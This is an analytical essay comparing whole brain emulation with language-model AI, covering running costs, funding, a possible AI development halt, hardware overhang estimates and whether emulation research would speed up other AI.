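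The memo's other main argument is that an emulation would cost tens to hundreds of times as much per hour as a person, and would compete mainly with other AIs. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 H100s needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, at 8 to 16 chips each. A language model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulated person would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, on the memo's assumptions, or about a million times as much. The emulation's document might be better, but it would have to be extraordinarily good to justify that cost.

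### What might change the order

Much more money might bring emulation sooner. According to the memo, the field's few hundred researchers share funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and hundreds of billions, the scale of AI spending, could bring emulation forward substantially. But the memo calls spending on that scale unlikely, and predicts that a sudden billion dollars would achieve little within five years, because training researchers and building laboratories takes time.

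The reply deserves more weight than the memo gives it. If a project that knew exactly what to do could finish in a year or so, most of the decades in Schons's forecast come from missing knowledge and a shortage of people, both of which money can reduce. Schons names funding as a bottleneck for small-animal emulations. But he doubts that gains from AI will multiply across the whole schedule, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical, and requires laboratory skills that take years to learn. Those obstacles would probably slow a well-funded project too. New findings could also add steps, for example if a model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron.

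A halt to other AI would help emulation more. Some people want both the halt and emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a discussion of a proposal to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, so that safety research could catch up. The hope is that a copied human would be easier to trust than a language model. But according to the memo, a small error in the emulated learning rules could act on the copy like a long course of drugs, and even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such a strange situation.

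The halt would also have to last from 2026 until the late 2040s, Schons's date. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an agreement could have no more than about a 3% risk of collapse each year. Governments would probably enforce it by restricting large clusters of AI chips, which emulations also need. They would have to exempt emulations and make sure nobody used the exemption to train a language model.

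The memo considers a shorter race, in which human-level AI already exists, governments stop further development, and an emulation takes *T* = 12 months to build. If the halt has a constant risk *h* of collapsing each month, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance of beating the collapse by about:

*h*Δ e^(−*hT*)

This gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation beforehand would save 0.3 months, so the gain is at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percentage points. The extra speed helps less when the halt is very stable, because the halt would last long enough anyway, or very unstable, because the halt would collapse too soon.

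Distilling emulations into smaller, cheaper networks wouldn't change the order, because engineers need a working emulation before they can distill it. Distilled emulations might become cheap enough to compete with well-paid people, but competing with AI designed for the job would be harder, because a faithful copy also keeps the parts of a person that the job doesn't need. Distillation therefore matters most for work that a customer wants a particular person to do.

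### Late software and cheap chips

Even a late emulation could have sudden effects if computing were already cheap when it arrived. Carl Shulman and Sandberg made this argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If the software arrives early, the first human-level machine needs an enormous computer, and its effects grow gradually as chips get cheaper. If it arrives late, its owners can use the accumulated computing, now called a hardware overhang, to run huge numbers of copies from the first day. Sceptics who think software is the hard part should therefore expect a more abrupt change when it comes.

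Sandberg measured the overhang in his 2014 model as the number of emulations that $1 million of hardware could run when the first one arrived. When hardware was the last requirement to be met, the number was between 0.001 and 1, so there was no overhang. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common results were below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶. Those extreme cases occur only if the brain turns out to be surprisingly simple and a breakthrough comes very late. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. The model also left out the cost of electricity.

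At today's prices, an emulation would be near the bottom of his range. The 20,000 H100s needed for one cost about $750 million, so $1 million buys about 1/750 of an emulation. The table shows when that would change if hardware costs kept halving at a steady rate.

| Emulations per $1 million | Cost halves every 2.5 years | Cost halves every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2050 | 2064 |
| 1,000 | 2075 | 2104 |

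If Schons's optimistic date is right, the first human emulation will arrive with almost no hardware overhang, but the overhang could be very large if emulation arrives as late as his widest error bars allow and hardware prices keep falling. Shulman and Sandberg's argument is therefore strongest if emulation arrives late, when it is least likely to come before other AI.

A hardware overhang would also allow more emulations rather than faster ones, since cheaper chips don't remove the limit of perhaps a few times human speed. A thousand fast copies of one engineer still wouldn't be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, and making one of them much smarter would mean changing a brain model that its builders might not understand. According to the memo, small biochemical changes already alter people's personalities, and raising someone's intelligence far above the human range would be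 a much larger change.

The overhang argument fits language models better than it fits emulation. A company that trains a model on 100,000 chips can then run 6,000 to 12,000 copies on the same chips, if each copy needs 8 to 16. Scanning a brain requires thousands of microscopes, which can't be used to run emulations.

Sandberg also pointed out that how much warning we get depends on which obstacle is overcome last. If it is hardware, the public will see working emulations of smaller animals for years before a human one is affordable. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough might come after a long period of seemingly little progress. The small-animal results so far look more like the second case, since computers have been fast enough to emulate a worm for decades. But a team would still have to scan and test a mouse before a human, which should give at least some months of notice.

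### Would emulation research speed up other AI?

Emulation research might affect when superintelligence arrives even if it never produces an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers will learn to copy useful parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole person. AI companies could then use a learning rule or circuit design from a partial emulation in their own systems. On this view, solving between 5% and 95% of the problem makes AI more powerful without producing the trustworthy human copy that was supposed to justify the work.

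The essay adds that researchers who use machine learning to fill gaps in their data would make this worse, because it's easier to train a missing component to be useful than to make it work as the human one does. The result would become more capable and less human. One commenter mostly agrees but thinks mapping the brain's wiring could do more good than harm.

The memo estimates that the effect is tiny. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the investment's share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending:

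time saved = share of AI progress × ($100 million ÷ annual spending) × 1 year

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time saved | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate of 3% rests partly on a list of twenty major advances in machine learning. The memo finds that neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and an image-recognition design from 1989. It finds a weak influence on five and none on thirteen, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The high case assumes a 20% chance per decade that brain research reveals something fundamental and speeds up AI by five years, an expected saving of one year per decade.

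The two sides disagree mainly about whether the past is a good guide. The essay explains the meagre record by arguing that neuroscience hasn't got far enough to offer much, and that a project close to emulating a brain would have far more worth using. That is plausible, and an average over seventy years can't rule it out. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding and employs a neuroscientist who hopes to find the brain's core algorithm, so at least some investors expect more from brains than the memo predicts.

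In the memo's formula, the speed-up is proportional to spending, so a $10 billion emulation programme would bring AI forward by about two and a half months in the central case and a year in the high one. Applying the formula at that scale is risky, because the programme would be several times larger than the whole field it is measured against. At current spending on emulation, a few days is a reasonable upper estimate. A programme large enough to give emulation a real chance of coming first would also be the most likely to speed up competing approaches to AI.
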